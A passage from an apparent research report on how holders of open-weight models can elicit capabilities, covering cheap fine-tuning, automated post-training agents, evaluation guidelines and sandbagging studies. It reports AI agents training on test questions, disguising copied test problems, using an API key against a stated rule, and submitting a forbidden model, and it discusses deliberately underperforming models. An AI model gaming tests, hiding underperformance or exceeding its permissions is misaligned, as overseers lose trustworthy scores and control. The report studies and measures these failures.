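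Petrov and Volkov propose "elicitation bounties", prizes for whoever gets the most out of a model on a given task. The organiser pays very little for the work it receives. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 500 hours spent on CAI would be worth $50,000, nearly seven times the prize fund. But the organiser can't be sure anyone will enter. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build hacking agents and none accepted, though CAI's makers entered without an invitation. A hospital that offered a bounty for its own software might get good work cheaply, or it might get no entries.

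### One researcher leads ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of visual puzzles unrelated to security. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. On 3 February 2026, a system by Johan Land, an independent researcher, took first place on the verified leaderboard with 72.9%, while the best commercial model scored 54.2%.

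In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) describes a system that uses one model from each of three companies, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, without changing their weights. The models produced up to 29 answers per puzzle, some from a text version of the grids, some from a picture, and some by writing a program. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the reasoning and chose two final answers, as the rules allow. On the public puzzles, this solved seven more of the 167 test grids than choosing the most common answers would have. Land developed the system over several months, using AI tools to help design it and write the code.

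The official run cost $38.99 per task, or nearly $4,700 for 120 tasks. GPT-5.2 alone had scored 52.9% at $1.90 per task, so Land's system scored 20 points higher at about 20 times the price. A full run on the public tasks cost him about $2,400, partly because the system needed more than one answer per puzzle. At that price, he couldn't afford to test which parts mattered by removing them one at a time, which he estimates would have cost tens of thousands of dollars. A laboratory could easily pay for such tests and drop whatever didn't help.

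Nine days later, Google's updated Gemini 3 Deep Think reached a reported 84.6%. Land had submitted his system in mid-December, so a better model overtook it within about two months. He had expected something like this, and thought the same design should still help stronger models, but by less. Work like Land's can give a holder some of next year's performance early. Whether that is worth months of effort depends on how soon a better model arrives and whether the holder can get it.

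Land also rented closed models, so his result is only indirect evidence about open weights. GPT-5.2 produced up to 21 of the 29 answers, which suggests a similar system could rely mainly on one model. A holder that can't send its data to outside companies would need that model to be open and also good at judging. Land found that GPT-5.2 judged better alone than in a mixed panel with the other two models.

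### Training on a thousand examples

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, January 2025) is a well-known case of cheap fine-tuning. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven GPU-hours, which would cost about $14 at the $2 an hour OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss. At run time, when the model was about to stop reasoning, the team's software inserted the word "Wait" to make it continue.

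| Version | Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| After s1's training | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| After s1's training, with the run-time trick | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek's version, trained on its R1 model's reasoning | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

Training accounts for most of the improvement. It added 23 points on AIME, while the run-time trick added two correct answers out of 30. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) gives margins of about three to six points for AIME scores of models like these, so the gain from the trick could be luck, but the gain from training almost certainly isn't. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, tested the trick separately and found that the model often repeated itself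 or switched back and forth between right and wrong answers. s1's score rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth.

The $14 does not cover most of the work. The team collected 59,000 questions and had Gemini write the reasoning for each one. It tested two Qwen models on the questions to find the hard ones, used Claude to grade their answers and sort the questions by subject, and then selected 1,000. Training on 1,000 random questions gave much worse results, while training on all 59,000 gave little improvement over the selected set. By the team's grading, only 54% of the worked solutions in the final set were correct, so it is unlikely that the model was mainly learning facts from them. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reads the s1 result as evidence that the ability to reason was already latent in the model.

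Researchers disagree about how much the selection matters. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) compared such models with others trained on examples that nobody had carefully selected, and found only a "marginal benefit" from selection. If so, a small team could skip selection, the part of the work that takes the most judgement. On the 2025 AIME, the small-data models scored higher than the original Qwen model but lower than models with large-scale training, which fits s1's comparison with DeepSeek's version.

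Most holders of a model, such as hospitals, need it to improve at tasks other than mathematics, but gains in mathematics often don't extend to other work. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 open-weight models tuned for reasoning, and most of those that had improved at mathematics didn't improve in other fields. In a controlled comparison on one 14-billion-parameter model, training on worked examples often made it worse at general tasks, while the gains from reinforcement learning on the same kind of mathematics problems carried over much better. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found the same pattern with two smaller models trained on identical data. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that reinforcement learning preserved other skills better than training on worked examples did, but that its gains outside mathematics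 were also limited.

This puts holders with little money at a disadvantage, since training on worked examples is cheaper than reinforcement learning. But the difference may be partly due to stopping the training too early. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reproduced the poor transfer with short training on worked examples, but not with longer training on the same amount of data.

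Longer training has its own risk when examples are scarce, because the model sees the same ones repeatedly. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) compared a model trained repeatedly on the same solutions with one trained on them once. Both scored about 70% on AIME problems. After further training to follow instructions, the first model fell to 22% and the second stayed at 71%. The test had only 59 problems and a margin of error of 13 to 16 points, but the first model's drop was much larger. A hospital that trained K3 repeatedly on a small set of known flaws might see no problem until it trained the model for something else.

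There is also less to gain from s1's recipe now than there was in 2025. The 9-billion-parameter model in the same study scored 76% on the 2025 and 2026 AIME before the experiment trained it. The s1 model, which has more than three times as many parameters, scored lower on the 2024 AIME. The exams differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but developers now seem to supply much of what s1 added. A small team is more likely to gain from examples of something that its model's developer didn't train for, and those are harder to find than mathematics problems.

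### How fast methods spread

Published elicitation methods spread within months. The best published result on InterCode-CTF rose from 40% when it came out in August 2023 to 95% by December 2024. The scaffold behind the 72% result appeared in September 2024, and six months later Imperturbable, an individual entrant in Palisade's competition, used a modified version of it in his 17 hours of work. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) lists nine published systems for testing or running hacking agents, from simple loops to scaffolds with several models and human feedback.

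Secrecy delayed the spread of one important method only briefly. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model to reason at length. By January 2025, DeepSeek had matched o1's performance and published its model's weights. Small teams then used the new models as teachers. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), s1's developers replaced Gemini's reasoning with DeepSeek's in a later version, s1.1. By May 2025, *LIMOPro* (2025) had trimmed three small training sets, each written by a different teacher model, so that models trained on them would give shorter answers.

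In these cases the small teams got their results cheaply because someone else had paid to train the teacher model. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on millions of samples, and s1 copied a thousand examples of what such training produces. Small teams can use this method only while some strong model's full reasoning is visible. An open-weight teacher is safer than a rented one because nobody can withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

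The developer of a model also can't assume that its own tests found the best method. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that, for some models, outsiders have reportedly used scaffolds to reveal greater cyber capabilities than testing before release had measured. Turtayev and colleagues report that in 2024 Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, raised scores on one type of software flaw in a Meta benchmark from 5% to 100% by changing the agent. Neither example involves a poorly funded holder, but both show that the best method may come from someone who didn't help build the model.

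A published scaffold still has to suit the task. Palisade's agent failed on challenges that needed a connection to another machine, even though Palisade knew the agent better than anyone. Land found that a poor text format for the grids could reduce performance by about 10%, and that detailed instructions made his system worse on the hardest puzzles, although they help in ordinary business software. Others can now read these lessons, but a team working on hospital records would have to discover its own.

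Other teams can use expert data only if its owner shares it. The s1 team's data included 182 questions from Stanford's doctoral exams in statistics, with handwritten solutions, and the team released it for anyone to use. The security firm has good reason not to publish its files, because they describe flaws in its customers' software and its advantage over competitors depends partly on keeping them private. If the hospital copied the firm's scaffold, it still wouldn't have the examples the firm used to train K3. The hospital has its own data but may have nobody who can turn it into training examples.

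People who can judge answers are the hardest input to copy. Wei and colleagues' agent got immediate confirmation when it found the right flag, so every extra attempt was useful. Land's puzzles had no such check. His system failed 39 test grids on the public set. In 17 of them it had produced a correct answer, but the judges passed over it, even though all three could read the full reasoning behind every answer. With a perfect judge, the same answers would have solved about 86% of the grids instead of 77%, at no extra generation cost.

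The hospital can test many suspected flaws without an expert if it has a running copy of the patient-records program. But to confirm a flaw that lets a nurse see records she shouldn't, someone has to know which records she is allowed to see. The hospital's staff know that, but they also need time to read K3's reports.

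## Can AI agents do the elicitation for holders without experts?

A coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex might be able to turn the hospital's data into training examples and run the training, even if nobody on the staff can. It can search the web for a method, write the training program, run it, read the error messages and try again. If it does this well enough, a holder needs a rented GPU and a subscription instead of a team of experts, and the security firm loses part of its advantage.

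### Ten hours on one GPU

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents can do this work. Each agent had a small base model, one H100 chip, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score on one benchmark. It got no starter code, training data or recommended settings, and nobody answered its questions. It could run the benchmark's scoring script while it worked but wasn't allowed to train on the test questions or submit a model that someone else had tuned. Each of four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, was paired with each of seven benchmarks, for 28 combinations. The benchmarks cover school and competition mathematics, science, programming, function calling, creative writing and health advice.

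In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. In the agent's first test, the untrained model solved none of 20 problems. The agent found public training data, wrote a filter to remove examples that resembled the test, and started training on 203,178 examples. Nearly six hours later, the training hit a time limit 38% of the way through. With about four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished training, and fixed a missing configuration file that had stopped the model from loading. That version scored 28.7%, and a last round with 30,000 examples reached 37.3%. The Opus 4.5 usage cost $4.62. An experienced engineer would probably have timed a short run first and saved most of those six hours.

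In the March 2026 version of the study, the best agent, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, averaged 23.2% across all the combinations, compared with 7.5% for the unmodified base models and 51.1% for the developers' own tuned versions.

Tripling the base models' score is less impressive given that the same models reached 18.1% with only a few worked examples in the prompt. The agent's remaining lead came entirely from function calling, where it scored 75.9% and prompting scored 1.7%. The other six benchmarks contribute about 17.5 points to the agent's weighted average and about 18.0 to the prompted models'. The comparison is a little unfair to the agent, whose models had to answer in a fixed chat format and, on most tests, without examples. Still, on those six benchmarks taken together, a holder could have done about as well with a better prompt and no training.

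Base models score so low partly because they answer in the wrong format. One scored 8.5% on multiple-choice science questions, where random guessing would score 25%. Rank and colleagues therefore expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily, by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers. They thought getting close to the developers' 51% would probably take reinforcement learning, training on a stronger model's answers, or new methods.

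The version of *PostTrainBench* for the machine-learning conference ICML gives 27.9% for the best agent, but agents have since passed 30%. By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) listed GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex at 36.2%, the highest score of any ready-made product in its comparison, and reported 39.0% for its own system.

Epoch AI, which charts the public leaderboard, says the combined score reflects broad competence at post-training. That is true of the agent but not of the models it produces, because the agent trains a separate model for each benchmark. The rules also make agents repeat work that the developers already did. A real holder would download the developer's tuned version, which is still better for general use than anything the agents have made from the base model. An agent is more useful for a narrow job that the developer didn't focus on.

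### Why narrow targets suit agents

Function calling is a job of this kind. The model gets a request and a description of a software function, and has to write a call to that function with the right values. One agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a function-calling test, while Google's tuned version scored 67%. An agent also trained SmolLM3-3B to score 91%, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's version.

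A program can score each function call immediately, so the agent gets quick feedback on whether a change helped. Public collections of function calls provide plenty of training examples. Google had to make one model that could chat, write code and work in many languages, whereas the agent could sacrifice all of those abilities to raise a single score.

The 89% is a best case. The same agent averaged only 30.8% on function calling across the four base models. There is also some reason to doubt how it reached 89%, because the public copy of the test has a section labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and the agent trained on it in several other runs. Rank and colleagues used another AI model to look for cheating and gave any run it flagged the untrained model's score. The 89% run evidently passed, although the researchers acknowledge that this check can miss violations. Later results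 make the general finding more convincing. In *TrainExplorer*'s comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol's models averaged 94.4% on function calling, compared with 85.0% for the developers' versions.

Agents do much worse on creative writing, where no program can mark the answers. The best agent in the comparison scored 36.7%, while the developers' versions scored 70.2%. The difficulty of marking doesn't fully explain the gap, because no agent scored above 12% on competition mathematics, which is easy to mark, compared with 29.2% for the developers' versions.

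In the hospital example, suppose staff have marked 2,000 old reports of security flaws as real or false. An agent could spend a night training a small model to sort K3's new reports, and a program could score every attempt. An agent would be less suited to training a model to find new flaws, because the hospital has few examples and each suspected flaw takes time to check. The agent also couldn't train K3, because K3 doesn't fit on one GPU.

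### A cheap night's work that needs checking

Rank and colleagues put the GPU cost at up to $30 for each combination of model and benchmark. The fees for the agent's own model varied much more, from less than $35 for several OpenAI and Kimi models to about $170 for the open-weight GLM-5 and between $600 and $750 for Opus 4.6. These fees apparently cover all 28 combinations, which would put Opus 4.6 at $21 to $27 per combination. At those prices, the hospital would pay at most about $57 for a night's work, less than the cost of one hour of a developer's time at $100 an hour.

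Agents averaged 10% to 12% after one hour and improved steadily with more time. Opus 4.5 levelled off after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten. Longer time limits seemed to add little, and the researchers abandoned 20-hour trials because agents often stopped before ten hours. A rich holder could instead start twenty agents and keep the best result. Scores vary enough between runs to make this worthwhile. For example, Opus 4.6's function-calling score had a standard deviation of 18 points. But picking the best result requires a test that the agents haven't cheated on.

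Cheating was common. The judge raised 23 flags for training on test material, spread across five agents. MiniMax M2.5 included all 448 science questions in its training data, repeated ten times. Opus 4.6, the agent with the highest average, also had the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs. In one case it copied programming problems from the test and changed only the function names, which made the copying harder to spot.

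Such an agent could give the hospital a model that scores very well but sorts new reports poorly. The hospital can protect itself by keeping perhaps 500 of its 2,000 marked reports on a machine that the agent can't reach, and using them only once, to test the finished model. This takes no expertise in machine learning, but someone has to know that it's necessary.

Written instructions aren't enough to prevent other violations. GPT-5.1 Codex Max had access to an OpenAI key that it was allowed to use only for scoring. It acknowledged this rule after two and a half hours, but at about the seventh hour, after several failed training attempts, it used the key to generate training data. The researchers think the rule was probably no longer in the model's context window. A hospital that lets an agent work near patient records should therefore also block the actions it forbids.

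In one of the violations, the training that Kimi K2.5 ran produced garbage, and it then submitted the tuned model that Qwen had already published. The benchmark's rules forbid this, but a holder with the same problem should use the published model.

### Dependence on closed agents

In March, closed models powered all of the best agents. Agents that ran on open-weight models scored from 13.9%, for GLM-5, down to 7.2%, slightly below the untouched base models. A holder of an open model would therefore have needed to rent a closed one to do the tuning. The provider could raise its price, refuse the work or withdraw the service. It would also receive whatever data the agent read, which alone might rule out this option for a hospital.

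The scaffold explains some of the gap. Rank and colleagues ran the open models only in OpenCode, a free scaffold. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 7.7% in OpenCode, compared with 19.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21.6% in OpenCode, so the open models were also weaker.

Newer open models have closed most of this gap. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. *TrainExplorer* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 31.7% in Claude Code, compared with 32.0% for K3 and 32.9% for the closed model Opus 4.8. K3's average includes only 9.7% on function calling, where Opus 4.8 scored 47.1%. If K3 had matched that score, it would have averaged about 34.8%, higher than Opus 4.8. A holder that can run K3 can therefore also use it as the elicitation agent.

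Better tools have helped open models further. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) turned the habits of experienced engineers into scripts and rules for an agent. The agent must use one fixed training program, try a small run before a large one, check its data for test questions, read a sample of the trained model's answers, and keep a log of every experiment. In OpenCode, these tools raised the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 12.1% to 19.6% and GPT-5.4 from 19.7% to 23.4%, halving the difference between them.

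The gains are less certain for any particular model. With the full set of tools in Codex, GPT-5.4 brought Qwen3-4B to 32.6%, but Rank and colleagues had already reached 31.7% with the same base model by putting examples in the prompt. When Yu and colleagues removed only the training tools, the score fell to 20.2%, well below the 26.7% that GPT-5.4 reached with none of the tools. Either the tools work badly without one another or the results vary a lot between runs.

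*TrainExplorer* gives the agent a library of over 300 research papers and has it change one part of the training at a time, so it can tell which change made the difference. This raised GLM-5.2 from 31.7% to 39.0%, above GPT-5.6 Sol's 36.2% in Codex. The study didn't test Sol in the same system, so the closed model may still be better with equal tools. But for a holder that can't use a closed model, it matters more that an open model with free tools can match a closed product. *TrainExplorer* says its code will be published.

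*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared open and closed models that used the same AutoTrainess tools. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open model, scored 36.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 27.8%. The open models ran at maximum reasoning and the OpenAI models at medium, which may explain part of the lead. Gao and colleagues had also downloaded useful datasets in advance, including some that other agents had found in earlier runs, which made the work easier for every model.

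The table brings together scores from the three studies and the March benchmark.

| Model that did the tuning | Weights | Tools | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | Closed | Claude Code | 23.2% |
| GLM-5, March | Open | OpenCode | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Codex | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | Claude Code | 32.9% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | Claude Code | 32.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | Claude Code | 31.7% |
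| GLM-5.2 | Open | TrainExplorer | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | AutoTrainess in OpenCode | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Open | AutoTrainess in OpenCode | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | AutoTrainess in Codex | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Open | AutoTrainess in Codex | 36.4% |

Few holders have the hardware for K3, so it matters whether a small model can do the job. Yu and colleagues found that one with 35 billion parameters did this work poorly. Gao and colleagues trained a newer model of that size on records of 324 sessions in which frontier models had carried out training tasks, and its score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%. A similarly trained model with 9 billion parameters reached only 16.5%. At one byte per parameter, the 35-billion-parameter model takes up 35 gigabytes and fits on a single H100, so the hospital could run it without sending any data outside.

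This still depends on stronger models, because they produced the sessions, but someone has to pay for those sessions only once. Gao and colleagues have published their data, so other holders can now train on it, much as small teams copied the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1.

All these scores come from one public benchmark, and the builders of the newer tools knew its seven tests, so the tools' gains may be smaller on a hospital's task. Gao and colleagues' small model is a partial exception because it was trained on 281 other tasks, though those also included mathematics and science.

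Agents could also reduce holders' dependence on developers who restrict access to specialised tools. In October 2026, AISI described an experiment in which it asked coding agents to rebuild biological AI tools from incomplete descriptions, and considered the consequences for controls on who may use such tools. The more reliably agents can rebuild these tools, the less keeping the original software private limits who can use them.

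### What the holder still has to supply

Agents still rely heavily on fine-tuning on worked examples, the cheaper training method, whose gains often fail to carry over to other tasks. In March, it was every agent's main method, and only agents running on Claude models used reinforcement learning, as a second stage. *TrainExplorer* reports that GLM-5.2 in Claude Code changed its overall strategy in 9.5% of cases, compared with 37.5% in the new system. Gao and colleagues point to a separate benchmark, Agent² RL-Bench, that tests whether agents can design, debug and run reinforcement learning within a fixed budget. A firm whose specialists do reinforcement learning well keeps an advantage on jobs where worked examples aren't enough.

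The other missing input is a way to score the result. *PostTrainBench* gives every agent a working scoring script, but the hospital would have to create one for its own task. Gao and colleagues' work suggests that much can go wrong. They used agents to turn published datasets into training tasks with automatic scoring. From 547 candidates, they got 315 tasks to run and kept 281 after removing those with unstable scores or too little difference between a strong and a weak model. The hospital's old reports may be harder to use than those datasets, which researchers had made for testing models. Hospital staff wrote the reports to help fix a computer system, and two of them may have marked the same kind of flaw differently.

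## How can a holder tell that a test has reached the model's limit?

Suppose the hospital writes a scoring program for the 100 known flaws in its patient-records software, and K3 in a free scaffold finds 45 of them. The staff rewrite the prompt and double the token budget, but the score stays at 45. Either K3 can't find the other 55 or the staff don't know how to get it to. The security firm finds 60 with the same weights, so K3 can do better, but the hospital couldn't have learned that from its own results.

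### What successes and failures prove

When K3 misses a flaw, the fault may lie with the tester rather than the model, so a score is a lower bound on what the model can do, provided that the successes are genuine. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) list ways a success may not be genuine. The model may have memorised the solution in training or made a lucky guess, or a bug in the task may have let a wrong answer through.

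Repeating a task rules out some bad luck. Suppose K3 has failed n times in a row on the same flaw, and the attempts are independent. If its chance of success per attempt were higher than

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

a run of n failures would happen less than 5% of the time. Ten failures are therefore compatible with a success rate of up to about 26%, 30 failures with about 10%, and 300 with about 1%. But these limits hold only for the setup that produced the failures. If the scaffold was cutting off half the instructions, even 300 failures are poor evidence about K3.

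A score that stops rising as the token budget grows is also weaker evidence of the model's limit than it looks. In its 2024 experiment with GPT-4, METR allowed 500,000 tokens per task, which it intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would use, and its agents' scores had levelled off by that point. But OpenAI's post-training raised the model's score from 5% to 30%, so anyone who had tested only the base model could easily have mistaken 5% for the limit.

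### Finding the failures that a tester can fix

METR's guidelines are meant to help a tester estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without doing all of that work first. The tester starts with the best available scaffold and at least basic fine-tuning, runs the model on a set of development tasks, and reads the failed runs to see what went wrong. How the tester handles each failure depends on how easy it would be to fix.

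| Kind of failure | Example | What METR advises |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The scaffold cuts off part of the instructions, or the model submits an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left | Fix it wherever it appears, even in the final test, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it on the development tasks, and accept any such failures in the final test |
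| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Either treat it as spurious, or fix it on the development tasks and accept what remains |

Non-experts can spot many spurious failures. METR expects that an attentive person who can follow complex instructions, but has no special knowledge of the task, could notice and correct the ones that come from a model's habits. For example, a model may wait for confirmation that nobody will give, or report that it can't use the internet when it can, and the hospital's IT staff could recognise both problems.

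It is harder to judge whether a failure is real. METR also calls a failure "real" when a better scaffold would solve the problem but would take a lot of work to design or build. Such failures stay in the final score. A hospital that followed the guidelines perfectly could therefore still get a lower result than a firm with engineers to spare, which would build the better scaffold.

The development tasks have to differ from those in the final test. If the staff adjust a prompt until it works on certain flaws, it may work only on those. The governments in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published shared advice on this in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends using two to five tasks for free experimentation, 70% to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% only once, for the final score.

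Under the UK AI Security Institute's elicitation protocol, researchers set a baseline, run a small pilot study and look for what the Institute calls egregious failures. They then try to exhaust the prompting techniques that might help. They report both failed and successful attempts, partly so that colleagues don't repeat the failed ones. This record also makes the result easier to interpret, since a score of 45 is better evidence of a limit after forty different attempts to raise it than after three. Still, the Institute describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and treats the more intuitive parts of its advice as provisional.

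Some results suggest a problem with the test itself. METR lists low scores even on easy tasks, which suggest poor elicitation, and very uneven results on one task, such as scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten. If the model scores much higher on the development tasks than on the final ones, the tester has probably fitted the setup too closely to the development tasks.

Holders of open weights often run the model themselves, so they also need to check their setup. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a self-hosted model may perform worse than it should because of a software bug, a wrongly formatted prompt, or quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. It advises trying a few tasks first and comparing the results with the developer's published scores. If K3 scores far below Moonshot's figures on the same test,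 the hospital should look for a fault in its setup before rewriting prompts.

At the end of the process, METR wants the testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. They don't have to rule out that another team, after trying 100 strategies, would find one that works, though ideally another team then tries to improve the result. When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation under them, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

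### What this asks of a small holder

METR hopes that a small team could do this much elicitation within a month, once it is set up and has experience with such tests. If the team is three people working full time, that is about 480 hours, or $48,000 at $100 an hour. The hospital has no such experience, so it would probably need longer or get less done. A night of automated fine-tuning costs less than $60, so checking whether the result is good can cost far more than producing it.

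Computing can add to the cost of testing. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, described a stricter method in an online comment about when Anthropic should tighten its safeguards. The method required about $1,000 of run-time computing per task, good scaffolding, and fine-tuning on similar tasks. For 25 tasks, the computing alone would cost about $25,000. A model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts, so a tester who ran fewer attempts to save money could easily miss a pass.

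The hospital may also have too few tasks. If it divides its 100 known flaws as the network suggests, it might use 5 for experimenting, 70 for tuning and 25 for the final test. Suppose K3 finds 15 of the 25, or 60%. With so few flaws, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points, so the result is compatible with the free scaffold's 45%, the firm's 60% and the 75% that another team might reach next year. Keeping 50 flaws for the final test would reduce the margin to about 14 points but leave fewer for tuning.

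The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science acknowledges that testers with few resources may have to skip some of its advice, and that nobody has settled which parts they should keep. Reading failed runs is a good candidate. If the hospital makes four attempts at each of 25 flaws and half the attempts fail, reading the failures at 20 minutes each would take about 17 hours. This reading could have a large effect, judging by the two scaffold settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. AI models can do some of it, although the network advises checking a sample of their judgements against people's.

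### Experiments with a known answer

To test how well elicitation works, researchers need a model whose true ability they already know. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) used models that performed well only when the prompt contained a password. The researchers measured performance with the password, then tried to recover that performance without it.

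A few good demonstrations were often enough to bring the models close to their full ability. For writing code and solving mathematics problems, fine-tuning on four correct solutions worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on 512. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter gives the model much less to learn from than a complete solution. When the task was to explain what was wrong with a piece of code, models trained on good examples stayed far below their full ability, however many examples they saw.

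The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the tuned models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their full ability. Adding more of these examples didn't close the gap. A holder that trains a model on mediocre work and sees the score level off may have reached the limit of its examples rather than the model's.

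Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where nobody can demonstrate the task but someone can tell whether an answer is right. It recovered most of the hidden ability in code and code explanations, but only if the model's visible performance was already good enough. The results were worse in mathematics, where the models' visible performance was so poor that they rarely produced correct solutions.

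A later experiment, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), gave the testers less information. One team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability on some tests. A second team of three or four people had to identify the underperforming models without knowing how many there were or how they had been trained. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, so the testers were far more experienced than those most holders could hire.

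After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, the testers had classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two underperforming models and suspected all three harmless ones. Prompts that should have exposed a hidden ability often raised the harmless models' scores just as much, even when the prompts were unrelated to the task. The testers then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and finished with two of the five correct.

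Both underperforming models nevertheless reached or exceeded their full ability after fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the task. The testers had time to train only one of them during the game. The researchers trained the other afterwards, and its score on capture-the-flag challenges rose by about 35 percentage points.

A holder has an easier job than the testers in this game, because it wants better performance and doesn't need to know why the model was underperforming. One harmless model gained 10 points on difficult science questions after training, which misled the testers but would please a holder. The noughts and crosses result is a better reason for caution. Most models became almost unbeatable after one demonstration, because the opponent always played the same moves and the model could copy the winning game. If the flaws in the hospital's final test were very similar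 to those in the training examples, the hospital could also mistake copying for skill.

The demonstrations also have to be close enough to the task. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one kind of mathematics problem also brought out hidden ability in others. Taylor and colleagues found that this worked for a model that underperformed broadly, but not for one that underperformed only on a particular kind of task. Training the models only to stop refusing requests recovered none of their hidden ability.

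### How far these results carry over

These experiments give some reason for optimism, but their models may have been unusually easy to elicit. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (October 2026) points out that success on an easily unlocked model may be due to a weak lock rather than a strong method. Greenblatt and colleagues found that very small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples as models locked later. They also note that their models had recently practised the hidden skill, which may have made it easier to elicit than an ability learned in pretraining and hardly used since.

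Their definition of a hidden ability also covers only what the right prompt could bring out. It excludes what a well-resourced holder can add through tools, scaffolds or training that teaches the model something new. Taylor and colleagues had only ten models across a practice game and the final game, a single team of testers, and mostly tasks with clear right answers. Nobody has shown that one demonstration is enough for work that is hard to grade, such as judging whether a nurse should have access to a record.

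Recent work intervenes on the model's internal activity instead. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) found that fine-tuning brought out hidden abilities where steering, which nudges a model's internal activity while it runs, failed. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports a more precise intervention, which sets a few internal signals to the values they have when the model is answering honestly. In eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, it recovered 94% to 101% of the missing performance, about as much as fine-tuning. Signals found with school science questions in one subject could also recover ability in another.

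Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues reported a related result for four open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (November 2026). They asked each model the same 400 questions twice, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly. They then compared the activity of its attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Switching off the small share of heads whose activity changed most recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off random ones. When the model was answering honestly, switching off the most-changed heads lowered its performance by at most 1.25 percentage points.

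Both methods need honest answers for comparison. The hospital has none for the 55 flaws K3 misses, because it has never seen K3 find them. For now, the methods are more useful against deliberate underperformance than for finding abilities that nobody has seen the model use.

### Who can supply the demonstrations?

A single good demonstration is easy to produce only for a person or model that can already do the task. Greenblatt and colleagues took many of their demonstrations from GPT-4, and Taylor and colleagues used solutions by Claude Opus 4, which was stronger than the models they were testing. The hospital could also rent a stronger model, if one exists that will do the work and the hospital is allowed to share the data with it. Otherwise, someone who knows how to search for flaws would have to write out the steps, because the hospital's list of known flaws doesn't show how to find them.

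The firm has such people on its staff, but the hospital might not need many hours of their time. If K3 already has the ability, a few worked examples may be enough, which fits the earlier finding that training very few parameters can bring out much of a latent skill. If each example took four hours to write, ten would cost $4,000 from a consultant charging $100 an hour. If K3 improved sharply after ten examples, the hospital would know that K3's earlier score had been too low. If it didn't improve, the hospital still couldn't tell whether the ability was missing or the examples were unsuitable.

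Training without demonstrations requires grading many of the model's answers. In one reinforcement-learning method, Greenblatt and colleagues generated and scored 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, or 32,000 in total. A program can score that many code solutions overnight, but a person who needed one minute per answer would take more than 500 hours. The method is therefore impractical for flaws that only the hospital's staff can confirm.

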